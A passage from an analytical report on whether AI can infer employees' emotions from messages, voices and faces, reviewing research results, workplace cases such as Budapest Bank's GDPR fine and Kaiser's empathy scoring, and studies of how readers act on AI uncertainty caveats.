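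The same volunteers also made voice recordings about what they had been doing and how it made them feel. The words in those recordings explained up to 10% of the variation, with the best result for happiness. People seem to reveal more when asked about their feelings than when messaging about something else. *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* also reports finding information about feelings in short recordings made by students who had just answered questions about their emotions.

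Even the number of words people used did not indicate the same emotions in both studies. The students in the speech study talked more when they felt good, while Carlier's volunteers typed more when they were angry or stressed and less when they were happy. An employer who treated a sudden increase in messages as a sign of enthusiasm could be mistaking anger or stress for it.

These results mostly show the limits of counting words, which is a crude method. A program that looks for the word "happy" can't tell "I'm happy" from "I'm not happy", but a language model can. The human judges' success suggests that a better method could detect more emotion in the same text.

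### What a correlation of 0.3 means for one person

As with faces, a correlation of 0.3 only slightly improves a guess about one person. Suppose an employee's mood averages 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so that it falls between 40 and 80 about two-thirds of the time. Someone who hasn't read her messages should guess 60, with a typical error of 20 points. Suppose also that the tone of her messages correlates with her mood at 0.3, and that today's messages are one standard deviation more negative than usual. The best guess then falls by 0.3 × 20, or 6 points, to 54, and the typical error falls to 20 × √(1 − 0.3²), or about 19.1.

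A correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the variance in her mood (0.3 squared), but reading the messages reduces the typical error in estimating her mood by less than 5%. Her mood could still easily be anywhere from 35 to 73. If the manager only wants to know whether she feels better or worse than usual, the formula used earlier for faces gives a 60% chance of being right.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Reduction in typical error | Chance of guessing "better or worse than usual" correctly |
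|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 29% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% | 86% |

All these figures are based on the assumption that mood and tone both follow bell curves. They show why an assistant would need a correlation well above those in the word-counting studies to tell a manager much about one person's mood on a given day.

### Labels from readers

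Developers usually train and test emotion models on text that people have already labelled. One of the best-known collections, GoEmotions, contains 58,009 Reddit comments averaging 13 words each. Crowd workers who had no part in the conversations labelled each comment from a list of 27 emotions. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 such datasets, 13 of which were labelled by people other than the writers. For the remaining dataset, people described occasions when they had felt each of seven given emotions.

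Labellers often disagree, and dataset builders commonly settle on a label by majority vote, which can hide how arbitrary the label is. Suppose 60% of all readers would call a comment annoyed and 40% would call it neutral. A panel of three randomly chosen readers would vote for "annoyed" about 65% of the time, and two such panels would disagree nearly half the time. If the panel chose "annoyed", a model that answered "neutral" would be marked wrong, although 40% of readers would agree with it.

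As with the voice benchmarks, a high score on such a dataset means agreement with observers, and recent models agree with them closely. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) compared models' ratings of the emotional content of words and images with people's ratings. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.9 or higher in many cases, though less closely for how calm or aroused the emotion was. The models' ratings also varied much less than people's.

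El-Tawil and colleagues also compared the ratings of a model that reads only text with those of observers and of the speakers themselves. They trained the model on observers' labels from podcasts, then tested it on transcripts of the recorded monologues described earlier. Its ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant the speakers felt had an agreement of 0.64 with observers' ratings, where 1 is perfect, and about 0.31 with the speakers' own.

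### Language models and the writer's own report

Several newer studies have put general language models to the harder test. Li and colleagues compared five of them, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with human readers on 729 social media posts that the authors had labelled themselves. They took the majority view of the five models and averaged the results across emotions:

| | Share of the author's emotions found | Share of assigned emotions that the author had chosen | Combined score (F1, from 0 to 1) |
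|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 50% | 38% | 0.40 |
| Readers similar to the author | 29% | 38% | 0.32 |
| Readers unlike the author | 24% | 36% | 0.28 |

The models did better than people mainly because they found more of the emotions the writers had chosen, and they were about as likely as people to name one the writer hadn't chosen. This gives some support to the claim that a model may read a message better than a manager would. But the readers in the study were strangers, whereas a manager usually knows the writer. The writers also labelled the emotions they thought their posts expressed, which are easier for a reader to identify than the emotions they privately felt.

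Human readers and AI models all did best when the wording was explicit, as when a post labelled with gratitude included "thank you". They did badly on many Reddit replies, which were shown without the surrounding conversation. A few messages copied from a long thread also lack that context.

Shu and colleagues collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, using phrases such as "I feel afraid". They hid the emotion word and asked 14 language models to supply it. The models seldom found the exact word, but some often identified the broader emotion. In one post, the writer was afraid after getting a role in a film because the director didn't know the writer had no acting experience. The opening line alone would suggest delight.

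A text may reveal much more about its author's emotions when it matters to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had an open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B, score each monologue for personal significance and estimate how the speaker felt. Its overall agreement with speakers on pleasantness was about 0.34, but this rose to 0.8 for the most personally significant monologues and was close to zero for the least significant. Overall agreement on how calm or excited they were was close to zero. One weakness is that the same model chose which monologues counted as significant, so it may have favoured those it could read easily. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it isn't encouraging for requests 1 and 2, because most messages at work are about files, meetings and deadlines.

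The best result comes from a 2026 competition in which 25 teams tried to predict how American service workers felt from what they wrote. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which used GPT-5. Its estimates correlated with the workers' own ratings at 0.667 for pleasantness and 0.554 for energy. An older method, supplied by the organisers for comparison, reached 0.557 and 0.299. A correlation of 0.667 explains 44% of the variance and cuts the typical error by about a quarter, which is far better than any result in the word-counting studies.

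But the workers were answering the question "How are you feeling?", and about half of the entries in the training data were plain lists of feeling words. The lists don't explain GPT-5's success, since it did slightly better on pleasantness when the researchers looked only at the essays. The researchers also included correctly rated examples in the prompt, some of them by the same writer. A manager who pastes in Dana's messages about a client call has neither advantage. The result is good evidence that a current model can understand a person who is trying to describe her feelings, but it doesn't show how well the model does with someone who is writing about work or hiding what she feels.

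Even at a correlation of 0.667, singling people out is difficult. Suppose an employer used estimates of this quality to pick the tenth of its staff who seemed unhappiest. If feelings and estimates both follow bell curves, only about 44% of those people would belong in the unhappiest tenth. At 0.3, about 22% would. Picking at random would get 10% right, so the estimates help, but most of the people on the list would be there by mistake.

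The competition also asked teams to predict how a worker's feelings would change by the next entry, which resembles what an employer wants from an early warning. Text didn't help in this test, which had only 46 cases. A simple model that used only the previous rating achieved a correlation of 0.615 for pleasantness, and adding the text lowered it to 0.430. Hryhoryeva and colleagues won this part as well, with a system that ignored the text. Previous ratings help predict change partly because someone who has just chosen the lowest rating can only stay there or go up. An employer who reads only messages wouldn't have those ratings.

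### Habits, groups and second languages

In Li's study, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better than readers who differed in at least two of these. Giving the models the same information about the writer made almost no practical difference. The study had too few people in each group to show whose posts readers misunderstood most, and all the writers lived in the United States.

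A writer's personal habits can matter more than any of this. One worker in the competition wrote "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" but rated the day's pleasantness at the exact midpoint of the scale. A model gave the entry the highest possible rating when it lacked that person's earlier entries, and the correct rating when it had them. On average, the writer's own history improved the estimates only a little, so most people's wording was probably closer to the norm, but a model could still misjudge an employee with unusual habits.

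Similar errors could affect whole groups of employees. Someone working in a second language may leave out softening phrases such as "would you mind" because she never learnt them. An autistic employee may write exactly what he means and no more. Speakers of some dialects may use words that sound friendly to each other but rude to outsiders. A model trained on labels from readers who share none of these backgrounds could misclassify any of their messages as irritated.

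Comparing each employee's messages with her own earlier ones would partly correct for differences in writing style. If an employee's style makes every message seem 10 points more hostile than she is, the error cancels out when the software looks for changes from her usual tone. But the error remains when HR compares her score with a colleague's, so she could seem more hostile every week even if they feel the same.

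### Burnout and people who leave

Request 1 covers burnout as well as anger, and a lasting condition could in principle be easier to detect than a passing emotion because it has weeks to affect what someone writes. *Smartphone language features may help identify adverse post-traumatic neuropsychiatric sequelae* examined what people typed on their phones after a trauma and found 14 language markers associated with the severity of particular symptoms, including two for depression and one for anxiety. Some of the markers were surprising. For example, people in more pain used more expressions of happiness.

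Carlier and colleagues, by contrast, found no reliable link between typing and either depression or average mood, though few of their volunteers had many symptoms of depression. Neither study measured burnout. An assistant that sees only a few messages has much less data than either research team had.

Vendors are more confident. Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics told Human Resources Director that passively collected data could be an "incredibly rich source of how people really feel", if employers were open about it and used it to improve conditions. He also said that combining such data with surveys and written comments gives better predictions of who will perform well or leave, but he gave no figures in the interview.

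A prediction about who will leave is at least easy to check, because the date of a resignation is known. But a system could predict resignations well without detecting any emotion. An employee who has accepted another job may send fewer messages because she is handing over her projects, and one who is moving abroad with her partner may be happy at work. If the vendor described its score as a measure of unhappiness, accurate predictions of resignations would not be evidence that the description was valid.

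### Tone, group mood and one person's state

Separating three tasks resolves the apparent contradictions in the evidence on text. The easiest is judging a message's tone. Models' ratings closely match readers', so an assistant is well equipped to tell an employee how her draft will come across, as in request 5. But people's reactions vary more than models' ratings do, so the assistant should allow for disagreement among readers. If a third of her colleagues would find the draft rude, confidently telling her only that it is "neutral" would mislead her.

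Judging the mood of a group is harder, but averaging helps. Suppose an assistant's estimate of each writer's mood is typically off by 19 points on a 100-point scale, and the errors are unrelated. Across 400 comments, the error in the average would be only about 1 point (19 divided by the square root of 400). For a team of five, it would be more than 8 points. Averages also protect privacy least in small teams.

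Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If staff all write more cheerfully than they feel because they doubt that the survey is anonymous, the average will be too high however many of them reply. More data can also make a misleading measure look more convincing. When Kross and colleagues simulated larger and larger samples, the relationship between emotion words and feelings eventually became statistically significant, but in three of the six models it ran in the wrong direction.

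The sensible way to check emotions inferred from text is to compare them with what people report feeling. The World Happiness Report (2022) describes two country-level studies that compared emotions expressed on social media in the United Kingdom and Austria with surveys of how people felt. HR could make the same comparison for request 4 by adding a question about mood to its anonymous survey. It would then need the assistant mainly to help explain the answers, by sorting the 400 comments into complaints about pay, scheduling and so on.

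Judging the state of a named person, as requests 1 and 2 require, is the hardest task. Errors in reading her messages can't be averaged out across other people, and her habits, her audience and her reasons for hiding things all affect the result. A week of her messages gives the software more to average, but if she is polite whatever she feels, she will probably be polite all week.

### Testing requests 1 and 2

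For request 1, researchers could adapt the test suggested for boredom on video calls. Employees would privately report at random moments over a few months how angry they felt, and complete an established burnout questionnaire at the start and end. The researchers would then give an assistant each person's recent work messages and the kind of background a manager might include, and ask it the manager's question.

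The answers would need to be more accurate than the manager's own guess and, as in the boredom test, more accurate than the answers of an assistant given only the background. The researchers should also report results separately for employees whose managers were already worried about them, since those are the people managers would ask about.

Request 2 needs a longer study because a weekly score has to track changes over time and compare people fairly. The score must also work for people who write in a second language or an unusual style, and produce few false alarms. In the invented company described earlier, 5% of employees are distressed and the software detects 70% of them. Most of its flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 3.7% of the other employees, instead of 20%.

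Volunteers in a confidential study have little reason to disguise their feelings. The researchers could give half of them a reason by paying a small bonus for each message that the software scored as cheerful. If the scores matched the private reports of the unpaid volunteers but not those of the paid ones, the software would work only when people had nothing to gain by fooling it.

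## What happened when employers measured emotion

Employers have bought software that measures emotion without waiting for studies like these. Most of the documented cases come from call centres, where employers already record calls and can run software over the recordings at little extra cost. Some cases are better established than others. A Hungarian regulator investigated a bank and issued a decision, but most of the other cases rest on accounts from workers, unions, vendors and journalists.

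The cases are also an unusual sample. Newspapers may report on software that breaks the law or humiliates someone, but they seldom cover software that helps or does nothing. Vendors publicise their successes, which skews the evidence the other way. So the cases can show how measuring emotion goes wrong, or occasionally right, but not how often either happens.

### Budapest Bank

Budapest Bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and staff used the list to decide whom to call back. This description comes from the Hungarian data protection authority's summary of the case in the European Data Protection Board's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

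*Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the software measured silences, interruptions, and the speed, volume and tone of speech. The investigation covered its use from May 2018 to September 2021. The bank also analysed its employees' voices to measure their performance. *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the bank used the results to rate the quality of work and make its call-handling staff more efficient. The authority's summary mentions only customers' emotions.

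The authority learnt of the analysis during a separate procedure and opened its own investigation in 2021. Customers were hardly in a position to complain, because the bank hadn't told them about the analysis or given them a way to object. According to Lewis Silkin, the bank said that an explanation would make the introduction to each call too long. The bank's own impact assessment had found that the analysis posed a high risk to people's rights, but the bank hadn't put the assessment's safeguards into practice.

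In February 2022 the authority fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000), the largest of the 75 Hungarian fines listed in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. The authority also ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions unless it could do so lawfully. The bank could keep analysing employees' data only as far as the purpose required, and had to inform them.

The scientific objection played an indirect part in this decision. The GDPR lets an organisation use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, the use is necessary for that interest, and people's rights don't outweigh it. The bank wanted to keep its customers, which is a legitimate enough aim. But DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022) reports that the authority found the software predicted emotions poorly. Lewis Silkin explains that the software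 was so inadequate that it couldn't serve the bank's aims in a way that was proportionate to people's rights.

The product's weak validity therefore undermined the bank's defence but wasn't itself an offence. The authority did not find that the bank had broken the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. A better product would have helped the bank with the balancing test, but the bank would still have been analysing people's voices without telling them. According to DLA Piper, the authority did accept that AI may assess people's emotions in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as some treatment of patients.

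The bank had also claimed that it made no automated decisions, since employees chose whom to call. The authority disagreed because the ranking influenced their choice. Lewis Silkin finds this questionable, as the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The authority's factual point is sensible whoever is right about the law, because an employee who works down a ranked list isn't making a fresh judgement about each customer.

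The same software analysed the voices of customers and employees, but its mistakes could do employees much more harm. A customer wrongly labelled as angry received an unnecessary phone call, while an error about an employee could count against him in an assessment of his work. An agent who happened to get more angry callers might also sound tenser than his colleagues without being any worse at the job. The AI Act's later ban covers the analysis of employees' voices but not customers'.

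### Coaching during the call

Cogito, now part of the software company Verint, advises call-centre agents while they are talking. Hot Air's *Machines are training human workers to be more compassionate* (2019) reproduces a news report on its use by about 1,700 agents at Humana Pharmacy, an American mail-order pharmacy. The software monitored most of their calls. One alert showed a speedometer with the message "You are speaking faster than usual". Another, the "empathy cue", suggested that the agent wasn't showing enough empathy and should think about how the customer felt.

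The agent can check the speed alert and slow down without anyone judging her feelings. The empathy cue requires a much longer inference, from the sound of her voice to her attitude towards the caller. Because both appear on the same screen, the firm evidence behind the speed alert may make the empathy cue seem more credible than it is.

It also matters who sees the alerts. Coaching that only the agent sees resembles a spelling checker, which most people accept. But the California Federation of Labor Unions cited Cogito, as used at Humana and the insurer MetLife, when it told legislators about software that reports on agents to their supervisors. The federation was campaigning for AB 1883 at the time, and its account is an allegation, not a regulator's finding.

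MetLife offers the closest thing to evidence of a benefit. In 2019 it told the New York Times that customer satisfaction had risen by 13% with the software, which about 1,500 of its agents were using. The figure may be accurate, and customers' interests matter too. But companies often change training and staffing when they introduce new software, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects.

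Even a real improvement wouldn't show that the software had detected empathy, because an occasional reminder to think about the customer might help no matter when it appeared. MetLife could have tested this by giving some agents the usual cues and others the same number of cues at random moments. If satisfaction rose equally in both groups, the improvement came from the reminders, and the emotion inference added nothing.

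### A hoarse voice at Kaiser Permanente

Nurses say that in summer 2024 Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, began testing an AI tool that rated the empathy and tone of voice of nurses and patients on its advice lines. The Markup interviewed seven current and former nurses for *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). Nurses signed a petition calling for patient privacy, more transparency and the right to use their professional judgement. The tests ended that November, although union representatives heard that managers might revive them.

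A Kaiser spokesperson declined to answer questions about the tool, so it isn't clear whether Kaiser stopped using it because of the petition or because it worked badly. One nurse, who spoke anonymously, said the tool "did not understand our job and would grade us wrong all the time". Debru Carthan, a Kaiser employee who sits on a union committee on AI, feared it would discriminate against nurses from different cultures. Cathy Kennedy, who leads the nurses' union, wants companies to show that AI systems are effective and fair before deploying them.

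Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' phone calls at Kaiser, told Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, that her hoarse voice had made her struggle with technology that scores her empathy. In CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*, which doesn't name her employer, she describes repeated pop-up messages saying that she lacks empathy, with instructions for changing how she sounds. She calls the pop-ups "frustrating, distracting, and to me, discriminatory", and worries that they could distract staff from a patient's emergency symptoms.

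Pillion says the software arrived around January 2026, well over a year after the nurses' trial ended. Her account is an allegation, and Kaiser says generally that it uses AI with human oversight and with patient safety in mind.

Still, the error she describes is plausible. Software that judges emotion from a voice typically uses pitch, loudness and roughness, and hoarseness changes all three regardless of how much the speaker cares. In the Barrett review's terms, this is a failure of specificity, because the supposed sign of low empathy also appears in people with sore or damaged throats.

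This kind of error doesn't average out over more calls. Suppose each agent takes 50 calls a day, and the software wrongly finds a lack of empathy in 4% of most agents' calls but 12% of Pillion's. In a five-day week, a typical colleague would get 10 false alerts and Pillion would get 30. A supervisor who saw only the totals would think she had a problem, and another month of data would make him more certain.

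(There is a complication. A hoarse voice might sound cold to callers as well, in which case the software would be right about the impression she makes and wrong about her empathy. If Kaiser wants to know whether patients feel cared for, it could ask them after the call. That would at least catch the patients who found her kind.)

Once AB 1883 takes effect, an employer may argue that an empathy score measures service rather than an "emotional state", and a court could have to decide.

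### Listening for "please" and "thank you"

In February 2026 Burger King was testing an assistant called Patty in 500 American restaurants, according to *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets that will track the friendliness of drive-through* (Durbin, 2026). Patty talks to employees through their headsets, and can recite recipes and warn a manager that the drinks machine is low on Diet Coke. It can also detect when employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and tell managers.

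Accounts differ on how Burger King uses the results from its AI, Patty. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI to Make Sure Human Employees Say* reports that Patty scores workers on friendliness and calls it a new phase of workplace surveillance. Burger King told the Associated Press that Patty was a coaching tool and was "not about scoring individuals". The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners with its new AI* gives an account between these two, saying that managers can ask how friendly their restaurant is.

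As with small teams, the restaurant's score may often be an individual's score anyway. If only one person takes the drive-through orders at lunch on Tuesday, a manager who asks about Tuesday lunch learns how often that person said "please".

Counting polite phrases measures speech, so it isn't emotion inference. The count is correct even when a cashier says "thank you" to a customer they loathe. An employer may reasonably require certain words, just as it may require a uniform. The European Commission gives a similar example, software that counts how often newsreaders smile.

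"Friendliness" can mean a way of behaving or a feeling towards people, so a manager who reads that Ana's friendliness has dropped may wonder what is wrong with her. She could be hoarse, or serving regulars who would find the script silly. Calling the figure "polite phrases per order" would remove most of the ambiguity, though it might reduce headset sales.

Burger King is "iterating" on ways for Patty to capture tone of voice as well as words, The Shortcut reports. If Patty classified a cashier as irritated or warm, it would be inferring emotion. OpenAI's ban on inferring individuals' emotions at work would then become relevant, because Patty runs on OpenAI's technology.

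### Faces in job interviews

HireVue, an American company that runs video interviews for employers, used to score applicants partly on their facial movements. The score was meant to predict job performance, so it didn't need to name an emotion, but it relied on the same kind of evidence as emotion recognition. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, arguing that the company's algorithms were secret, unproven and likely to be biased.

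In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped the facial analysis. The company said that applicants' words had become a much better predictor as language software improved, and that the images added little. It also mentioned public concern. HireVue made the decision itself, and it continued to score applicants' answers.

HireVue's reason is more informative than most statements by vendors, because it counts against a feature the company had been selling. It also had an outcome to check its scores against. Employers rate the people they hire, so HireVue could see whether the faces improved a prediction it could already make from the words. The boredom test proposed earlier relies on the same kind of comparison. (Employers' ratings of their staff have their own biases, and nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done.)

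HireVue's result doesn't show that faces reveal nothing about emotion. An applicant may be visibly nervous and turn out to be an excellent accountant.

### Chat and email

Cases about text are harder to find, even though requests 1 and 2 both concern messages. Aware, an American company, sells software that classifies the sentiment and toxicity of employees' messages on systems such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Its chief executive told CNBC in 2024 that the analytics product reports on groups without naming anyone. A separate product for investigations can identify individuals.

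Employers could use the group reports to see how staff react to a new policy. This is close to request 4, except that employees wrote the messages to one another rather than in answer to a survey. The company describes what the product is supposed to do, but doesn't say whether its results match what employees say they feel.

A 2026 lawsuit by 26 Meta employees concerns alleged productivity scores, not emotion inference. Such scores can be unfair even if no one infers employees' emotions.

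Inferring emotion from text may produce fewer public cases because it does less harm, or because nobody notices it. Pillion could see the pop-ups that said she lacked empathy. An employee whose manager pastes her messages into an assistant doesn't see the analysis, so if she later misses a promotion, she has no reason to connect the two.

### Effects on the people measured

A 2023 survey by Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Sean O'Brady of McMaster University covered call centres in four developed countries. According to The Markup, workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Nearly half of the respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful. An earlier study by the same researchers linked performance monitoring to emotional exhaustion.

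These results cover AI management and monitoring in general, so they don't show how much emotion scoring adds. Less time between calls would tire people whether or not software judged their tone. Kaiser's nurses report both time pressure and emotion scoring. They say they once had about ten minutes after a call to write notes or collect themselves, and now often get 30 seconds or less. They also say managers criticise them for calls longer than 15 minutes, though Kaiser denies using average call length to assess performance. The empathy score may be a small part of the reason a nurse is exhausted.

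Harsh employers may also be more likely to monitor workers, in which case some of the stress would have existed before the software. But Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a Kaiser nurse and union steward, told The Markup that nurses already felt harassed by surveillance and that the plan to have AI grade their calls made the feeling worse. Her account describes a change within one workplace rather than a difference between employers, though it relies on her recollection.

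Monitoring can also change the behaviour it measures. An agent who receives an empathy cue can't make herself care more within seconds, but she can sound more caring. If she learns which tone the software scores highly, her score will rise and become a worse guide to what she feels. Some employers wouldn't mind, because they are paying for the tone, but then they have no reason to say they are measuring empathy.

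Monitoring can also suppress real warmth. One Kaiser nurse said she used to help patients with humour but no longer felt comfortable doing so, because the calls are recorded and jokes aren't in the script. She was talking about monitoring in general, but a tool that rewards a standard way of sounding kind could have the same effect.

There is much less evidence on dismissals and resignations. Sanchez hadn't seen a nurse lose her job over long calls, though she feared that the pressure would lead some to quit or retire early. The case of the pregnant healthcare worker who left after her employer criticised her mood is more direct, but it is a single second-hand account.

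A large employer could fill this gap fairly easily by introducing emotion scoring at its call centres in a random order. It could then compare resignations, sick leave and customer satisfaction, which it already records, between centres that had the software and those still waiting for it. The results might favour the software, particularly if no one but the agents saw their scores.

### Which objection made the difference

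Counting the cases by ground takes some judgement, because the people who objected usually gave several reasons at once.

| Case | Main objections | What happened | Ground that did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Bank | No notice, no way to object, no valid legal basis, poor accuracy | Fine, and an order to stop unless the bank complied | Law, with help from validity |
| Cogito at MetLife and Humana | Bias, unreliability and intrusion, according to a union | The union cited it in support of AB 1883 | None yet in the workplaces themselves |
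| Kaiser nurses' trial | Patient privacy, transparency, professional judgement, wrong grades | Kaiser ended the tests without giving a public reason | Unknown |
| Pillion's empathy score | Wrong and discriminatory results, distraction | She campaigned for new laws | None yet |
| HireVue | Secrecy, bias, lack of proof | The company withdrew facial analysis | Validity, with help from public concern |
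| Patty | Surveillance | Burger King continued to develop it | None yet |

The law was the deciding factor in one case and scientific validity in another. Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion inference from its face-analysis service would be a second case decided by validity, though it involved a product rather than a particular workplace. Privacy wasn't clearly decisive on its own in any of them, but it mattered in the Hungarian case because the authority was enforcing a data protection law, and the duties to inform people and let them object exist largely to protect their privacy.

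Objections about validity succeeded only where someone could get the evidence. HireVue could see from its own scores how little facial analysis added, and the Hungarian authority could demand the bank's documents. Pillion has a good argument that the software is wrong about her, but the scores and recordings that might prove it belong to her employer.

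## Whether readers act on a stated uncertainty

A manager asks an assistant whether an employee named Dana is angry, and it replies, "She may be, but I can't be sure." If the caveat leads the manager to talk to Dana, answering is easy to defend. If the manager remembers only that Dana may be angry, refusing to answer would have been better for Dana. Researchers have tested how people respond to such caveats, but mostly with medical and general-knowledge questions rather than questions about colleagues.

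### Three kinds of uncertainty

"I can't be sure" can express at least three different doubts:

- Uncertainty about the person: Dana may be angry or only busy, and two messages are too few to tell. Asking her might settle it.
- Uncertainty about the method: even a year of messages might not reveal whether someone is angry. Only research that compares messages with people's own reports could settle that.
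- Uncertainty about the question: Dana might resent the client calls and enjoy the rest of her job. "Is she angry?" then has no single right answer, and the manager would need to ask something more precise.

A single percentage hides doubts about the method and the question. If the assistant says there is a 70% chance that Dana is angry, the manager will probably assume that about 70 of every 100 people who write such messages are angry, but nobody has counted. The figure might only mean that 70% of readers would call the messages angry.

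Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% is correct if reading chat messages works, that there is a 50% chance it works, and that otherwise Dana is as likely to be angry as anyone else, which is 10%. The overall chance that she is angry is then 40% (half of 70% plus half of 10%). This figure accounts for doubt about the method, but the manager still can't see that it depends mainly on whether the method works. She might paste in more messages to get a more certain answer, which wouldn't help if messages don't reveal anger. And if "angry" has no clear meaning in Dana's case, neither percentage measures anything.

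Giving more detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make readers more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with the help of an AI that was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for each answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, some saw the doubtful words shaded red, and the rest saw no uncertainty information. The single score made people less confident in their own answers but no more likely to agree with the AI. The shading made them agree with it more. The scores for each step led them to check less elsewhere, perhaps because the display felt like a check in itself. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

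That experiment divided uncertainty by where it arose in the answer. Nobody seems to have tested dividing it by kind, but the experiment is still a reason to be cautious about replacing one percentage with three.

### How well models know when they are wrong

A caveat is useful only if it appears when the answer is doubtful. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) calls it a "consolidated finding" that language models tend to be overconfident.

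The confidence percentages that AI models give are also less exact than they look. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models asked for a number from 0 to 100 mostly pick from a few round ones. On a scale from 60 to 100, their answers still clustered near the top. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence is more closely related to how committed it is to an answer than to whether the answer is right.

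Models' internal signals are often a better guide to their reliability than what they tell users. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, readers would have rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would have been higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, but users don't normally see them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar gap between models' internal signals and the confidence they state.

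Most of this research used older or smaller models, and the leading assistants of late 2026 may be better calibrated on factual questions. Their calibration on feelings is harder to check, because researchers would need confidential self-reports from many people like Dana to find out whether answers given with 70% confidence were right 70% of the time.

In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated how likely learners were to succeed at each step of a task. Its estimates were too high by about 33 percentage points on average, and they barely distinguished the steps where learners succeeded from those where they failed. With more context, the overestimate grew to 47 points, and the model distinguished success from failure only slightly better. Yet it gave similar estimates each time the researchers repeated the question. A manager who asks about an employee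 twice and gets the same answer could easily take that as confirmation.

### What readers do with a hedge

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording of the explanations, which could begin "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose and fell with the wording, as it should. Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers became better at judging which answers to trust.

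Participants' own answers to the questions didn't improve, however. They followed the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they did slightly worse than the model would have. Most of them didn't know the subject, so learning that an answer was doubtful didn't give them a better one. A manager is in a stronger position because she can ask Dana, but this helps only if the caveat prompts her to do so.

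Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, tested whether caveats prompt people to check. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on only half the questions. For two of these groups, the AI hedged half of its answers, chosen at random, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…"). The table gives the share of questions that each group answered correctly:

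| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| When the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |
| All questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges helped when the AI was wrong, but people who never saw its answer still did much better on those questions. Most of the difference probably comes from how many people checked for themselves. Without the AI, 93% searched the internet, compared with 27% of those who saw first-person hedges and 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. By analogy, a manager who receives even a hedged answer about Dana may be less likely to ask her.

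Whether a hedged answer is better than no answer depends on how often the AI is right. If the percentages in the table held regardless of the system's accuracy, unhedged answers would be better than no answers only if the system were right more than about 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, the threshold falls to about 58%. These thresholds come from medical questions that people could look up, so they don't transfer directly to Dana. But they show how a caveat can make answering easier to defend without making it safe regardless of accuracy.

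Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person hedges, citing Kim and colleagues. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and tells developers to test them with a product's actual users.

The wording used to express uncertainty strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". In Kim's experiment, however, people still agreed with about 73% of the answers that began with a first-person hedge. One likely reason is that a full explanation with links followed the hedge, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise confidence. A caveat before three persuasive paragraphs about Dana's tone may therefore have little effect on whether readers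 believe them.

Readers also disagree about what hedging words mean. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. "It's possible that Dana is angry" could reassure one manager and alarm another.

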